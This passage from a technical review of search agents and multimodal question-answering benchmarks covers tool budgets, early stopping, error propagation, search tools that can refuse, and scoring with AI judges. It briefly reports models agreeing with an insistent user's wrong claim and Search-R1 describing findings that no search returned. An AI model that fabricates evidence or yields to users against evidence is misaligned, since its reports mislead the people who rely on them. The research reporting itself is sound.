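Much of the controller's advantage over BATS comes from the rule that every overrun scores zero. BATS's answers took more than 200 tokens to reach, so its score jumps from 5.8 to 52.5 when the token limit rises from 200 to 300. The number of calls allowed stays the same. At the two looser limits, BATS and the controller are about equal. BATS was also designed for budgets of up to 100 calls per tool, so a test with at most three is weak evidence of how the two would compare in ordinary use.

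The controller's lead also depends on the model. Some of its gains were smaller with GPT-5.4 Mini, and BATS or BAVT often did better at the higher limits with Qwen3.5-122B. Averaged over all three models, the controller was 5.3 F1 points ahead of BAVT. Because BAVT uses the same underlying search method, this difference is probably the best estimate of what the scoring adds.

Fang and colleagues report two experiments on the parts of the controller, with conflicting results. In one, with a limit of two calls and 300 tokens, the full system's F1 is 15% to 40% higher than BAVT's, depending on the benchmark. In the other, the improvement is 5.7% to 18.4%. The appendix describes the first experiment in more detail but doesn't explain the difference. Both experiments show that the controller helps, but they don't reliably establish by how much.

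The first experiment has another odd result. Removing any one of four components (the budget penalty, the division by cost, the structural signals or the fixed rules) lowers the average F1 to about BAVT's level. Either the components work only in combination, or the full system differed from the reduced versions in some other way.

Fang and colleagues also warn that medium limits sometimes give better results than high ones, perhaps because extra searches bring in irrelevant material. In one set of runs on Bamboogle, F1 was 60.5 with a limit of two calls and 300 tokens, but 55.8 with three calls and 500 tokens. In the main results for Qwen3-32B, however, the controller's scores rose with every increase in the limits on all four benchmarks. The drop on Bamboogle may therefore be due to chance, and it isn't good evidence that higher limits lower scores.

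### People and agents searching the same documents

*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (Borchmann, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents spend their effort as sensibly as people, who may change approach or give up after a few searches find nothing. Its benchmark, MADQA, has 2,250 questions about 800 PDF documents, including financial reports, legal filings and restaurant menus. About 17% of the questions are multi-hop. For one of these, an agent must add figures from two reports to find Minnesota's total excess revenue from building permits between 2014 and 2019.

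People and agents answered the 500 test questions with the same keyword search tool. People and the best agent, which ran Gemini 3 Pro, both scored 82.2%. But people had about half of the answers after their first query, while the agent had about 12% and caught up only after roughly nine steps. In a conference talk, *How Agents and Humans Reason Over Document Collections* (2026), Borchmann and colleagues describe the best agents as five times less efficient than people.

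The limit can change which model scores best. Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 with three steps or fewer, but better when both had a generous limit. A developer who needs quick answers could easily choose the wrong model by looking only at scores under the generous limit.

To measure how effort relates to success, Borchmann and colleagues sort the questions from fewest steps to most. They then go through the list and add up the difference between each result (1 for correct, 0 for wrong) and the average accuracy:

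Dₖ = Σ (yⱼ − ȳ), for the first k questions

K = max Dₖ − min Dₖ.

Here yⱼ is the result on question j and ȳ is the average accuracy. Suppose an agent gets two of four questions right, so ȳ is 0.5. If the two right answers took the fewest steps, the values of D are 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 0, and K is 1. If right and wrong answers alternate, the values of D are 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 0, and K is 0.5. A high K usually means the agent spent most of its effort on questions it got wrong.

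| Searcher | Accuracy | K |
|---|---|---|
| People | 82.2% | 14.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.2% | 25.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.6% | 35.1 |
| GPT-5 | 77.7% | 52.6 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 66.9% | 73.2 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 19.5% | 28.6 |

People had the lowest K, but a low K isn't always a good sign. GPT-4.1 Nano's K is close to Gemini's because Nano failed at every level of effort, and it declined to answer 48% of the questions. A high K can also reflect hard questions rather than waste, since these take longer and go wrong more often even for a sensible searcher. People were right 86% of the time when they answered within a minute and 68% when they took more than ten minutes. K is most useful for comparing searchers with similar accuracy, such as the people and Gemini.

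The more accurate agents also changed their queries substantially after a failed search, while weaker ones often just reworded them. A reworded query uses as much of the budget as a substantially different one.

In another setup, which gave it more freedom, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote code to go through the documents and called further copies of a model to read parts of them. It scored 70.5%, ten points lower than with the simple search tool. The run cost about $850 for the 500 questions, or $2.41 per correct answer.

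Borchmann and colleagues attribute the ceiling of about 80% to the limits of current search methods, because people scored 99.4% when given the right pages. But they also reserved a fifth of the test for questions that none of their models had solved, so about 80% was close to the highest score those models could get, whatever their budget.

### Whether newer models still stop early

The models that Liu and colleagues tested in 2025 often left most of their budget unused. Several papers from 2026 report similar behavior, though mainly on long research tasks. *Don't Stop Early* (2026) lists premature stopping as one of three recurring failures in systems that write research reports. To prevent this, the paper proposes setting out what evidence each step needs before the step begins. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026), agents tended to settle on the first explanation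 that looked defensible, so an outside program made them continue. In one run, the agent did more work but kept its original answer.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an extreme case in which Qwen3.7-Max had to complete a research project but stopped after four turns and about 65 seconds, with a hypothesis and no experiment. This is a single example, and a research project has no short answer that would make stopping early reasonable.

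An agent can also be right to stop well short of the limit. *Just-In-Time Agent Memory with Runtime Agentic Research* (2026) describes an agent that searches long conversations and stories for information. It is allowed up to 20 rounds per question, but on three of the four benchmarks it finished at least 82.8% of questions within five. On every benchmark, it used all 20 for at most 4.7% of questions. The agent stops when it judges its evidence sufficient, so the number of rounds alone doesn't show whether it stopped too soon.

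Other recent results suggest the opposite. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) had seven agents answer HotpotQA questions in at most eight actions, including the final answer. In some runs, the researchers made the search tool return only paragraphs from unrelated questions. The models whose opinions they recorded recognized 97% to 100% of these results as useless, but most kept searching until they ran out of actions.

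On 284 questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated five results in a row as useless. Without intervention, it answered at that point only once. When a program left answering as the only option, it got 114 of the 284 right from memory. Claude Sonnet 5 was better at stopping, but it still used up its budget on 45% of the questions where it rated five results in a row as useless.

Zhang and colleagues also told the models their budget, as Liu and colleagues had. Their prompt included a countdown, said that the model could answer from memory, and warned that an unanswered question would count as wrong. All four open models they tested got more questions right. But when the search tool was broken, the three smaller models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, mostly waited until their last action to answer. With 16 actions instead of eight, they made about twice as many calls and got no more questions right.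 Stating a price for each call didn't change this.

Both kinds of failure may occur because agents stop searching only when they find a plausible answer. An agent on BrowseComp often finds one after a few searches and stops, although the answer is wrong. With a broken search tool, the agent finds no plausible answer and keeps searching. If so, a countdown can make an agent search further or answer in time, but it won't help the agent judge whether the next search is worth making.

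The strongest models of late 2026, which none of these experiments used, may estimate their own progress more accurately. Finding out would require testing them under several different tool-call limits.

### Which questions gain from more calls

Extra calls help most when a question has many possible starting points. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) sorts failed attempts by the stage where they went wrong. On BrowseComp, about 78% of these failures happened during exploration, before the agent had found a reliable direction. Separate attempts at the same BrowseComp question also used increasingly different queries, while queries stayed much more alike on two other benchmarks, FRAMES and GAIA. A new attempt at a BrowseComp question is therefore likely to run searches that earlier attempts did not, which fits the large gain BATS got from trying again.

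The agent also needs a way to recognize the right answer. Removing the checking step lowered BATS's score by 3.3 points on BrowseComp, where an answer must satisfy several clues, but by only 1.0 point on HLE-Search. Liu and colleagues point out that HLE-Search questions are shorter and contain fewer details to check.

A typical two-hop question needs only a few tool calls. With a limit of three, most of the systems that Fang and colleagues tested averaged about two calls on the questions where they stayed within the limits. A few spare calls are useful if a search fails, but there is rarely a use for a hundred.

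The Ben Piazza question needs at least three calls, one each for the text, the posters and the table. With a limit of two, the model would have to guess or rely on memory. A limit of ten would leave room to repeat a failed search or look at the posters one by one. More than ten calls would add little, because all the candidates are in one short table. If the image tool can't detect the half face on the poster, a better one would help more than a higher limit.

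## How early mistakes spread, and knowing when to stop

Every hop gives a language model another chance to make a mistake. As a simplification, suppose that each hop is right with probability p, errors are independent, and one wrong hop always makes the final answer wrong. The model then answers an n-hop question correctly with probability pⁿ. If p is 0.9, that is 81% for two hops, 66% for four and 35% for ten. To get 90% of four-hop questions right, the model would need to get each hop right 97.4% of the time.

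Errors at different hops are rarely independent, because some questions are harder than others at every hop. Suppose a model gets every hop right on half the questions and gets each hop right 80% of the time on the rest. It averages 90% per hop, but it answers (1 + 0.8⁴)/2 = 70% of four-hop questions correctly, compared with 0.9⁴ = 66% if errors were independent.

### After a wrong first hop

The assumption that one wrong hop ruins the answer is also too strong. Talmor and colleagues checked it on MultiModalQA's cross-modal questions with ImplicitDecomp. When the first hop was right, the final answers averaged 63.9 F1. When it was wrong, they still averaged 37.4. The results for each operation help to explain why:

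| Operation | F1 of the first hop | F1 of the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Compose | 62.3 | 50.8 |
| Compare | 55.7 | 61.1 |
| Intersect | 33.5 | 55.1 |

A comparison question has only two candidates and usually names one of them, so a guess is right about half the time. One question, for example, asks whether Wes Johnson worked first on *Fallout 4* or on the game whose cover shows a man holding a gun. A system that picks the wrong cover can still answer correctly by choosing *Fallout 4* when that is the earlier game.

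In an intersection, the first hop often returns a list. If the list contains the right album and two wrong ones, its F1 is low, but the second hop can remove the wrong albums. The second hop can't correct the first this way in compose, the only operation where the final score is lower than the first-hop score. Even in compose, a system can sometimes skip the first hop because the context contains only one plausible answer.

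A better model therefore needs a separate probability for answers that follow a mistake. If the first hop is right with probability p, and the final answer is right with probability a after a correct first hop and b after a wrong one, then

P(right answer) = p × a + (1 − p) × b.

In the simple model, b is zero, so an answer earns no credit after a wrong first hop. If the averages of 63.9 and 37.4 come from the same questions as ImplicitDecomp's overall cross-modal score of 51.7, the system got the first hop right about 54% of the time, and about a third of its total credit came after a wrong first hop. With b at zero, it would have scored about 35.

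Talmor and colleagues conclude from the gap between 63.9 and 37.4 that the system relies on its first-hop answer. It probably does, but the gap may overstate how much. A question with a blurry poster and a confusing table is likely to cause errors at both hops, even if the second hop doesn't use the first hop's answer. A cleaner test would replace the wrong first-hop answers with correct ones and rerun only the second hop.

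Being able to recover from a mistake matters more in longer chains. Suppose a hop is right 90% of the time when the previous hop was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. If the first hop is right 90% of the time, the chance of being right is 83% after two hops, 78% after three and 75% after four. Without recovery, it would be 66% after four.

### Knowing both facts but not combining them

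The simple model is also too optimistic because of the compositionality gap, which means that a language model can answer every hop correctly on its own and still get the whole question wrong. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* compares models mainly on 100 examples of each of four tasks, such as naming the capital of the country that contains a given park. Its percentages cover only the examples where a model could do every hop separately.

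The gap shrinks as models get larger, from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% for the largest, but it doesn't improve between 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. Models that write out their reasoning have smaller gaps. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini has a gap of 18%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, and DeepSeek-R1 has a gap of 31%, compared with 41% for its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. OpenAI hasn't published enough about o4-mini to show whether reasoning explains the whole difference between it and GPT-4o.

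Even an 18% gap lowers accuracy substantially. A model that is right on each hop 90% of the time knows both facts for 81% of two-hop questions, but it answers only 0.81 × 0.82 = 66% of the questions correctly. This is about the same accuracy as the simple model gives for four hops.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show how large the gap is for the best models of late 2026. The gap should also matter less to a model with tools, because the first reply is in the context when the model starts the second hop, but a wrong reply stays in the context too.

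### A wrong answer already in the conversation

Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, tested whether models abandon a wrong answer when they receive the evidence against it. They used BrowseComp-Plus and four open-weight models with 30 to 120 billion parameters:

1. Each model answered all 830 questions closed-book. The researchers kept the questions it got wrong, along with its wrong answers.
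2. They assembled up to 3,000 words of passages for each question, including one that contained the gold answer.
3. The model received the question and passages again, either alone or with its wrong answer already in the conversation.
4. Another AI model judged the new answer.

In one version, the wrong answer appeared as the model's own confident statement ("The answer is ..."). In another, a user who was certain of it asked the model to confirm it. The table shows the share of correct answers.

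| Model | Questions | No earlier answer | Model's own confident answer | Insistent user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 542 | 96.5% | 95.4% | 94.1% |
| gpt-oss | 493 | 94.9% | 92.9% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 285 | 93.7% | 93.7% | 90.2% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 523 | 73.2% | 57.2% | 40.3% |

Three of the models almost always corrected themselves when the wrong answer was their own. Nemotron scored 16.1 points lower with the earlier answer than without it, although the passages were the same. Adding the earlier answer made it get 102 questions wrong that it had got right, and corrected only 18.

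The models also failed in different ways when the user insisted. Nemotron mostly agreed with the user. Of the 67 correct answers that gpt-oss lost, 34 became abstentions and only 19 repeated the user's claim. The user had asked the model to confirm the claim, so some of these abstentions may just mean that it couldn't.

An early guess does more damage when the evidence is weak. In another condition, the passages were on the right topic but didn't contain the gold answer. Without an earlier answer, Gemma abstained on 383 of these questions. When its confident wrong answer was in the conversation, it repeated that answer on 160 of them. A search agent often has only passages like these after a few unsuccessful searches, so it may later treat a guess it wrote down early as a finding.

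Models may correct an earlier answer more easily when the evidence is short and clear. In a smaller experiment with nine questions, Pagadala and colleagues gave five models only the decisive excerpts, and none of the 180 responses repeated the earlier answer. But that answer was hedged ("My best guess ... but I'm not sure"), which may also help explain the result. Even with the longer passages, Nemotron repeated hedged answers only 7.5% of the time.

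### Getting the evidence to the model

An agent that has to search may never see the evidence that would correct it. Pagadala and colleagues let Qwen3.5 and Nemotron search for up to 20 rounds. In some runs, they put a gold page at the top of the first result list. In others, they put either the decisive passage or, for comparison, an unhelpful one into the context before the agent began.

The table gives two percentages in each cell, first without the wrong earlier answer and then with it.

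| | Qwen3.5 | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|
| Gold page appeared in the results, no help | 44% / 44% | 42% / 31% |
| Agent opened a decisive source, no help | 24% / 32% | 19% / 8% |
| Agent opened a decisive source, gold page listed first | 40% / 36% | 38% / 46% |
| Correct answer, decisive passage supplied | 92% / 84% | 46% / 35% |

The agents opened a decisive source less than half of the time, even when the right page was at the top of the list. Supplying the decisive passage instead of an unhelpful one raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron. These tests used only 25 or 26 questions per model, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 66 points for Qwen3.5 and from 8 to 40 for Nemotron.

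Longer result lists helped much less. In a separate test on 100 questions, returning 20 results per search instead of five raised the share of gold pages found by 8.6 points, but accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, well within the margin of error.

Some systems also lose pages after retrieving them, because they choose a limited number of passages to show the model that writes the answer. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *DetouR*, separate this loss from a failed search with a formula:

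P(all gold passages reach the model) = P(all retrieved) × P(all kept, given that all were retrieved).

Unlike pⁿ, this doesn't assume independence, because the second factor counts only questions where the search succeeded.

Further searching can make the second factor worse. A common way to merge result lists favors passages that appear in several of them. When an agent repeats almost the same query, the passages it had already found move up the merged list and push out a gold passage that only one search found. For IRCoT on 2WikiMultihopQA, the share of questions with all the gold passages in the final context peaked after two or three searches and then fell by 10.9 points. When Chen and colleagues left out the results of nearly identical queries, the share fell by only 0.3 points.

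When an agent repeats a query, one remedy is to search instead for a page linked from one it has already found. For example, an agent was asked where Nancy Lincoln's husband, Thomas, was buried. It had found her page, which links to his, but it searched for Joseph Hanks instead. Following links, together with a better way of choosing the final passages, raised exact match (EM) by an average of 4.0 points on 2WikiMultihopQA and 1.4 on HotpotQA, without extra searches.

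### Having the answer and still not giving it

Misreading was not the main reason Nemotron scored low when it had the decisive passage. In 19 of 51 such runs, it kept searching until it had used all 20 rounds and then returned no text, even though Pagadala and colleagues had removed the search tool at the end and asked for a final answer. Requiring an agent to answer when its budget runs out therefore does not always produce an answer.

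When Nemotron did give an answer that the scoring program could read, it was right in 21 of 26 cases (81%). With the same questions and passages but no search tool, it was right 89% of the time. Having the option to search seems to have hurt its performance, though the two tests also differed in other settings.

The scoring program wrongly counted a few answers as missing because it accepted only lines that began with "Exact answer:", and Nemotron sometimes put these words in bold. Accepting the bold text raises Nemotron's correct answers in this test from 21 to 25.

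Other agents have the opposite problem and answer too early. ExecutionRAG seemed to do this more often once its register had reduced the failures caused by missing evidence.

### Search tools that can refuse

Agents stop at the wrong time partly because a search tool normally returns results even when none are relevant. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, tested what happens when the tool can refuse to return results. They used 257 questions from Natural Questions, 300 from HotpotQA and a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages. To make a question unanswerable, they hid the gold articles and any other passage containing the answer.

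With an ordinary search tool, the agents often gave wrong answers to these questions, and 65% of the wrong answers were copied from an irrelevant passage. In the main test, the tool replaced the results with a short message that began "No reliable results were found for this query". Another version of the message added an instruction to try another query or answer "unknown". For comparison, the researchers left the tool unchanged and used the prompt to instruct the agent to answer "unknown" if it had no supporting evidence.

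The table shows how often each agent abstained on the unanswerable questions, averaged over the two datasets.

| Agent | Ordinary results | Instruction in the prompt | Refusal | Refusal with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 19% | 94% | 97% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31% | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 36% | 57% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 14% | 3% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 21% | 4% | 6% |
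| Search-R1 | 0% | not tested | 1% | 5% |

The refusal raised the average for the two Qwen3 models from 23% to 97%. Showing the usual passages with a warning that they might be irrelevant had almost no effect. The agents seem to use whatever passages they can see.

Sonnet and Opus mostly ignored the refusal and answered from memory. This isn't necessarily a failure, since after a refusal Opus answered about 45% of the unanswerable questions correctly and about 47% incorrectly. The prompt instruction made Opus abstain more often, but it reduced correct answers by about 16 points and wrong ones by only 4.

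Whether this is a good trade depends on the cost of a wrong answer. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs c, and an abstention is worth 0, then an answer that is right with probability p has an expected value of p − (1 − p)c. The agent should answer if

p > c / (1 + c).

If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, answering is worthwhile only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. Opus's answers from memory are right about half the time, so their rewards and penalties roughly cancel out. A user who needs a source for every answer would penalize wrong answers much more heavily.

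When wrong answers carry no penalty, as in Search-R1's training, the threshold for answering is zero and the agent should always guess. In 72% of the wrong answers Search-R1 gave after refusals, its reasoning described a finding that no search had returned. For example, after four refusals in a row, it wrote that it had "found out" who Laertes's father was.

Search agents can be trained to abstain from answering. *EchoSpec* (2026) compares one such agent with Search-R1 on seven question sets. The agent answered 34.9% of all questions correctly, compared with 38.4% for Search-R1, but 47.1% of the answers it gave were right, compared with 38.4% for Search-R1. These averages imply that, per 100 questions, it gave about 3.5 fewer right answers and about 22 fewer wrong ones.

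### Why a search tool can't easily tell when to refuse

In the main test, the tool refused exactly when it should have because the researchers had hidden the evidence themselves. A real tool has to decide from the search results whether to refuse. Chandradevan and colleagues tried several detectors for this with Qwen3-8B. The table gives the results for Natural Questions first and HotpotQA second. A question counts as refused if the tool refused at least one of its searches.

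| Detector | Unanswerable questions refused | Answerable questions refused | Abstention on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern of search scores | 16% / 37% | 5% / 7% | 26% / 26% |
| Model that compares query and passage | 26% / 39% | 4% / 6% | 29% / 32% |
| The same, less strict about false refusals | 46% / 61% | 8% / 11% | 45% / 45% |
| Language model as judge | 61% / 71% | 28% / 34% | 54% / 57% |
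| Perfect knowledge | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 91% / 97% |

A search score measures how closely a passage resembles the query, and a passage can be very similar without containing the answer. For example, an article about the right football club in the wrong season may score higher than one about the right season. Passages are even harder to judge in multi-hop questions, because a useful passage may contain only the name needed for the next search, and a detector that looks for the final answer would reject it.

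False refusals can also outnumber correct ones when most questions are answerable. Suppose 100 of 1,000 questions have no answer in the collection. At the rates for Natural Questions, the language-model judge would refuse 61 of those 100, but also about 256 of the other 900, so about four in five of its refusals would be wrong. The stricter comparison model would refuse about 26 unanswerable questions and 39 answerable ones.

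How much false refusals lower accuracy depends on the agent. With the language-model judge, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on answerable questions from Natural Questions fell only from 31.5% to 30.4%, probably because it would have failed on most of the refused questions anyway. On HotpotQA, Haiku's accuracy fell from 54.0% to 45.3%. A developer should therefore measure false refusals with the agent that will use the tool.

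### When the answer is a whole list

An agent looking for one fact can stop when it finds an answer that fits every clue. If the question asks for every item that meets a condition, finding ten correct items doesn't show whether there is an eleventh. The agent has to judge whether its searches covered all the places where another item could be.

*DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 900 tasks in 17 fields that call for exhaustive lists instead of single answers. *WideSearch* has 200 tasks that require agents to collect many facts and organize them. Most of the systems in its original tests completed close to 0% of the tasks, and the best completed 7%.

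Agents can score this low even when they find many of the items. If a task has 20 independent items and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes the whole task about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). An early mistake can also do more damage in these tasks than in a single-answer question. An agent that misreads the condition at the start may leave out a whole group of items, and nothing in the rest of its list will look wrong.

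### Finding the step that failed

A wrong final answer can come from any of these failures, and the remedies are different. Pagadala and colleagues propose a set of checks for a company's own search system, based on their experiments. They require a set of questions with known answers and known supporting passages, and a record of every query, result, opened page and final reply. A developer can use the same checks to tell four kinds of failure apart:

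1. **Evidence never retrieved, or retrieved but not opened.** Check whether the gold page appears in any result list. If not, put it at the top of the first list and run the agent again. If the agent now opens the page and answers correctly, the search was the problem. If it still doesn't open the page, a better retriever won't be enough.
2. **Retrieved but not opened, or read but not believed.** Put the decisive passage directly into the context. If this corrects the answer, the passage wasn't reaching the model before. The record may show that the agent never opened the page, or that the system cut the passage out afterwards.
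3. **Read but not believed, or believed but not delivered.** Turn off the search tool and supply the same passage, once with the earlier wrong answer in the conversation and once without it. If the model fails only with the earlier answer, it is holding on to its mistake. If it succeeds both times but gives no answer when it can search, the problem is in how it stops.

A model that fails in both conversations despite having the passage has a different problem with understanding or combining the evidence. Nemotron got 27% of its questions wrong even when the conversation contained no earlier answer.

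The checks can distinguish failures that look the same in a model's output. In one set of 100 questions, Qwen3.5 repeated its earlier wrong answer ten times and Nemotron 21 times. Qwen3.5 had retrieved the gold page in eight of its ten cases but opened it in only three. Nemotron hadn't retrieved it in any of its 21. A better search might have helped Nemotron, while Qwen3.5 mainly needed to open the pages it had already found.

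Running each check once isn't enough to diagnose a failure on a single question. When Pagadala and colleagues repeated an unchanged test of Qwen3.5, the model's accuracy fell from 29% to 25% by chance. A developer should run each version several times or compare the versions over many questions.

The same checks work for images. In the earlier example about Ben Piazza's films, a model asks a text tool about the poster, gets *Mask* and gives that as its answer. The developer could see from the record that the model never called the image tool. If the developer then supplies the posters and the model still answers *Mask*, it may have misread them or kept its earlier answer. To find out which, the developer could tell the model in words that the poster for *Tell Me That You Love Me, Junie Moon* shows half a woman's face. A model that had only misread the picture should then change its answer.

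## What a benchmark score shows and what it hides

The MultiModalQA scores published since 2021 come from systems that answered different sets of questions, received different evidence and were scored by different rules, so the scores are not a reliable record of progress.

Two of the systems were trained on the benchmark's own training questions: ImplicitDecomp (Talmor and colleagues) and UniMMQA (Luo, Shen and Deng, 2023, *Unifying Text, Tables, and Images for Multimodal Question Answering*). The other four give instructions to a general-purpose model without training it on the benchmark. They are the ChatGPT system (Rajabzadeh and colleagues), MAMMQA (Rajput, Anvekar and colleagues, 2025, *Rethinking Information Synthesis in Multimodal Question Answering*), *LILaC* (Yun, Lee and Han, 2026) and EDMA (Mezzi and colleagues).

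| System | Model | Trained on the benchmark | Evidence | Questions | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImplicitDecomp (2021) | RoBERTa and ViLBERT | Yes | Supplied | Test | 49.3 | 55.9 |
| One sub-question at a time (2023) | ChatGPT | No | Supplied, plus web search | Development | 43.7 | 61.0 |
| UniMMQA (2023) | T5, 3 billion parameters | Yes | Supplied | Unclear | 73.7 or 75.5 | 80.1 |
| MAMMQA (2025) | GPT-4o mini | No | Supplied | Probably development | 76.4 | – |
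| LILaC (2026) | Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | No | Found by searching | Development | 44.6 | 52.0 |
| EDMA (2026) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | Supplied | Development | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| People (2021) | – | – | Supplied | 145 questions | 86.2 | 91.2 |

### Why the scores don't form one ranking

Rajabzadeh and colleagues claim substantial improvements over the state of the art, but they compared their method only with other ways of connecting language models to tools, not with trained systems. The older ImplicitDecomp has a higher EM than their method (49.3 against 43.7) but a lower F1 (55.9 against 61.0), so which one ranks higher depends on the metric.

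The two scores also come from different questions. Rajput and colleagues list 48.8 for ImplicitDecomp, which scored 49.3 on the test set, so their figure is probably its development score. On that basis, the ChatGPT system is about five EM points behind.

The same difference probably explains why UniMMQA has two scores. Rajput and colleagues list it at 75.5, and Mezzi and colleagues at 73.7. Both are right if the higher score is for development questions and the lower one for test questions. MAMMQA's lead over UniMMQA is 0.9 points using the higher score and 2.7 using the lower one.

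Researchers often use the development questions because the test answers aren't public. The drawback is that anyone can adjust a prompt until it does well on those questions, and the published answers can end up in a model's training data.

Even scores reported on the development set may come from different questions. EDMA's EM scores on MultiModalQA are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests a sample of 500 of the 2,441 development questions. *Subtraction Gets You More* (2026) uses its own split, with 1,317 test questions and a collection of 419,750 passages, tables and images to search.

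Training on the benchmark gives a system another advantage, because it learns how the gold answers are worded. Mezzi and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a prompt that told it to plan before answering. It scored 61.4 EM and 73.1 F1, below a 3-billion-parameter model from 2023. But an AI judge gave the same method 85.6, so much of the gap probably comes from wording.

LILaC had the harder task of finding its evidence among about 3,200 web pages, with an average of 37 passages, tables and images each. It passes only the three best items to the model that writes the answer. Yun and colleagues kept that model the same and changed the retriever:

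| Retriever | Gold items among the top three | EM |
|---|---|---|
| VisRAG-Ret, which searches page images | 50.1% | 22.2 |
| ColPali, which searches page images | 58.7% | 23.6 |
| NV-Embed-v2, which searches text descriptions | 60.2% | 37.2 |
| LILaC with mmE5 | 54.8% | 40.7 |
| LILaC with MM-Embed | 69.1% | 44.6 |

A better retriever doubled the score of an unchanged model, but finding more gold items didn't always help. NV-Embed-v2 found more of them than LILaC with mmE5 but led to fewer correct answers, probably because its text descriptions of pictures left out details needed to answer the questions.

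Having to search for evidence may not fully explain LILaC's low place in the ranking, because supplying the evidence doesn't guarantee a higher score. With a Qwen2.5-VL model of the same size and the evidence supplied, MAMMQA scored 67.6, but ordinary step-by-step prompting scored only 33.8, which is 11 points below LILaC. The prompt may account for part of this 11-point difference, since Yun and colleagues tell their model to answer in a single word or phrase, which suits exact matching.

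Papers may use different rules for "exact match". Mezzi and colleagues chose not to score MAMMQA by exact match because its long answers would score unfairly low. Rajput and colleagues nevertheless report 76.4 as an exact-match score. They may have extracted a short answer from each reply or used a more lenient rule.

### How the highest-scoring system works

Of the six systems in the table, EDMA has the highest score, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 is well behind the best models of late 2026. One of its questions asks which state served by Contour Airlines has a tall metal arch on a river. The system works like this:

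1. The model lists the requirements for the answer, such as being a state, being on the airline's list of destinations and having the arch.
2. It checks every table row, paragraph and picture against each requirement.
3. It uses what it found in one modality to filter the candidates in another. Here, a picture of the arch narrows the airline's table to the row for St. Louis.
4. A program scores each possible route by how sharply it separates the candidates, and the model answers from the best route (Missouri).

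The score in step 4 is called logical entropy. If a filter divides the candidates into groups with shares p₁, p₂ and so on, then

H = 1 − Σ pᵢ²,

and a lower H is better. Keeping five of ten candidates gives 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5, and keeping one gives 1 − (0.1² + 0.9²) = 0.18.

A filter can have a low H and still keep the wrong candidate. One that keeps only the wrong row also gets 0.18, as does one that keeps nine rows out of ten. Mezzi and colleagues found that wrong answers had higher entropy on average, but that many of EDMA's mistakes came from choosing a low-entropy route with the wrong candidates.

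### String matching and AI judges

Exact match rejects some correct answers. Talmor and colleagues judged 94.5% of the human answers to MultiModalQA to be right, but the exact-match score was 86.2, so about 12 of the 145 answers lost credit because of their wording.

An AI judge is a language model that receives the question, the gold answer and the system's reply, and decides whether the reply is right. *Constrained Dominant Sets for Multimodal Document Question Answering* (2026) includes the instructions for its judge, GPT-4o mini. The judge must ignore differences such as synonyms, abbreviations and punctuation, and treat 0.82 and 82% as the same number. It may accept extra detail that doesn't contradict the gold answer. But it must reject a reply that names the right people but reverses the relation between them. F1 could score such a reply highly because it uses the same words as the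 gold answer.

Judges make mistakes too. The table shows EDMA's results on MultiModalQA with six models and the share of questions on which it correctly combined evidence from different modalities.

| Model running EDMA | EM | AI judge | Evidence combined correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.8 | 88.9 | 91% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 80.4 | 83.2 | 86% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 79.4 | 82.5 | 85% |
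| GPT-5.2 | 80.0 | 80.5 | 82% |
| Nemotron Nano 12B | 79.0 | 75.1 | 76% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 79.0 | 65.9 | 70% |

The six models' EM scores are within four points of each other, but their judge scores are spread over 23 points. Nova's judge score is 13 points lower than its EM score, which is odd because a judge should accept any reply identical to the gold answer. Either the judge rejected many exact matches, or the two scores come from different sets of replies, or one of the numbers is wrong. The judge ranks the six models in the same order as the last column does, so its scores seem to be the better guide to their relative ability here.

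EDMA's measured advantage also depends on the metric. With Claude, it beat the planning prompt by 21.4 points on EM but by only 3.3 on the judge's scores, so most of the EM gain seems to come from shorter answers in the expected form. The gain in the judge's scores was larger with the weakest models, such as 10.5 points with Nemotron.

On ManyModalQA, the two metrics rank the methods in opposite order. Claude scored 82.0 EM with EDMA and 70.0 when simply asked for the answer, but its judge scores were 90.0 with EDMA and 93.0 with the simple prompt. The EM scores on this benchmark are all multiples of 2, which suggests that only 50 questions were used, so the three-point difference in judge scores would equal one or two answers.

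A developer can correct for a judge's mistakes after measuring them on a sample that people have checked. Suppose the judge accepts a share r of the right answers and a share w of the wrong ones. If a system's true accuracy is a, its measured accuracy is

m = a × r + (1 − a) × w,

and so a = (m − w) / (r − w). If r is 0.95 and w is 0.10, a system with a true accuracy of 80% scores 78%, while one with a true accuracy of 40% scores 44%. The judge's mistakes make the two systems look more alike than they are.

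This correction assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes with every system. The judge may make different mistakes if, for example, one system writes long replies that mention several possible answers. The human check should therefore include replies from each system in the comparison.

### Wrong labels

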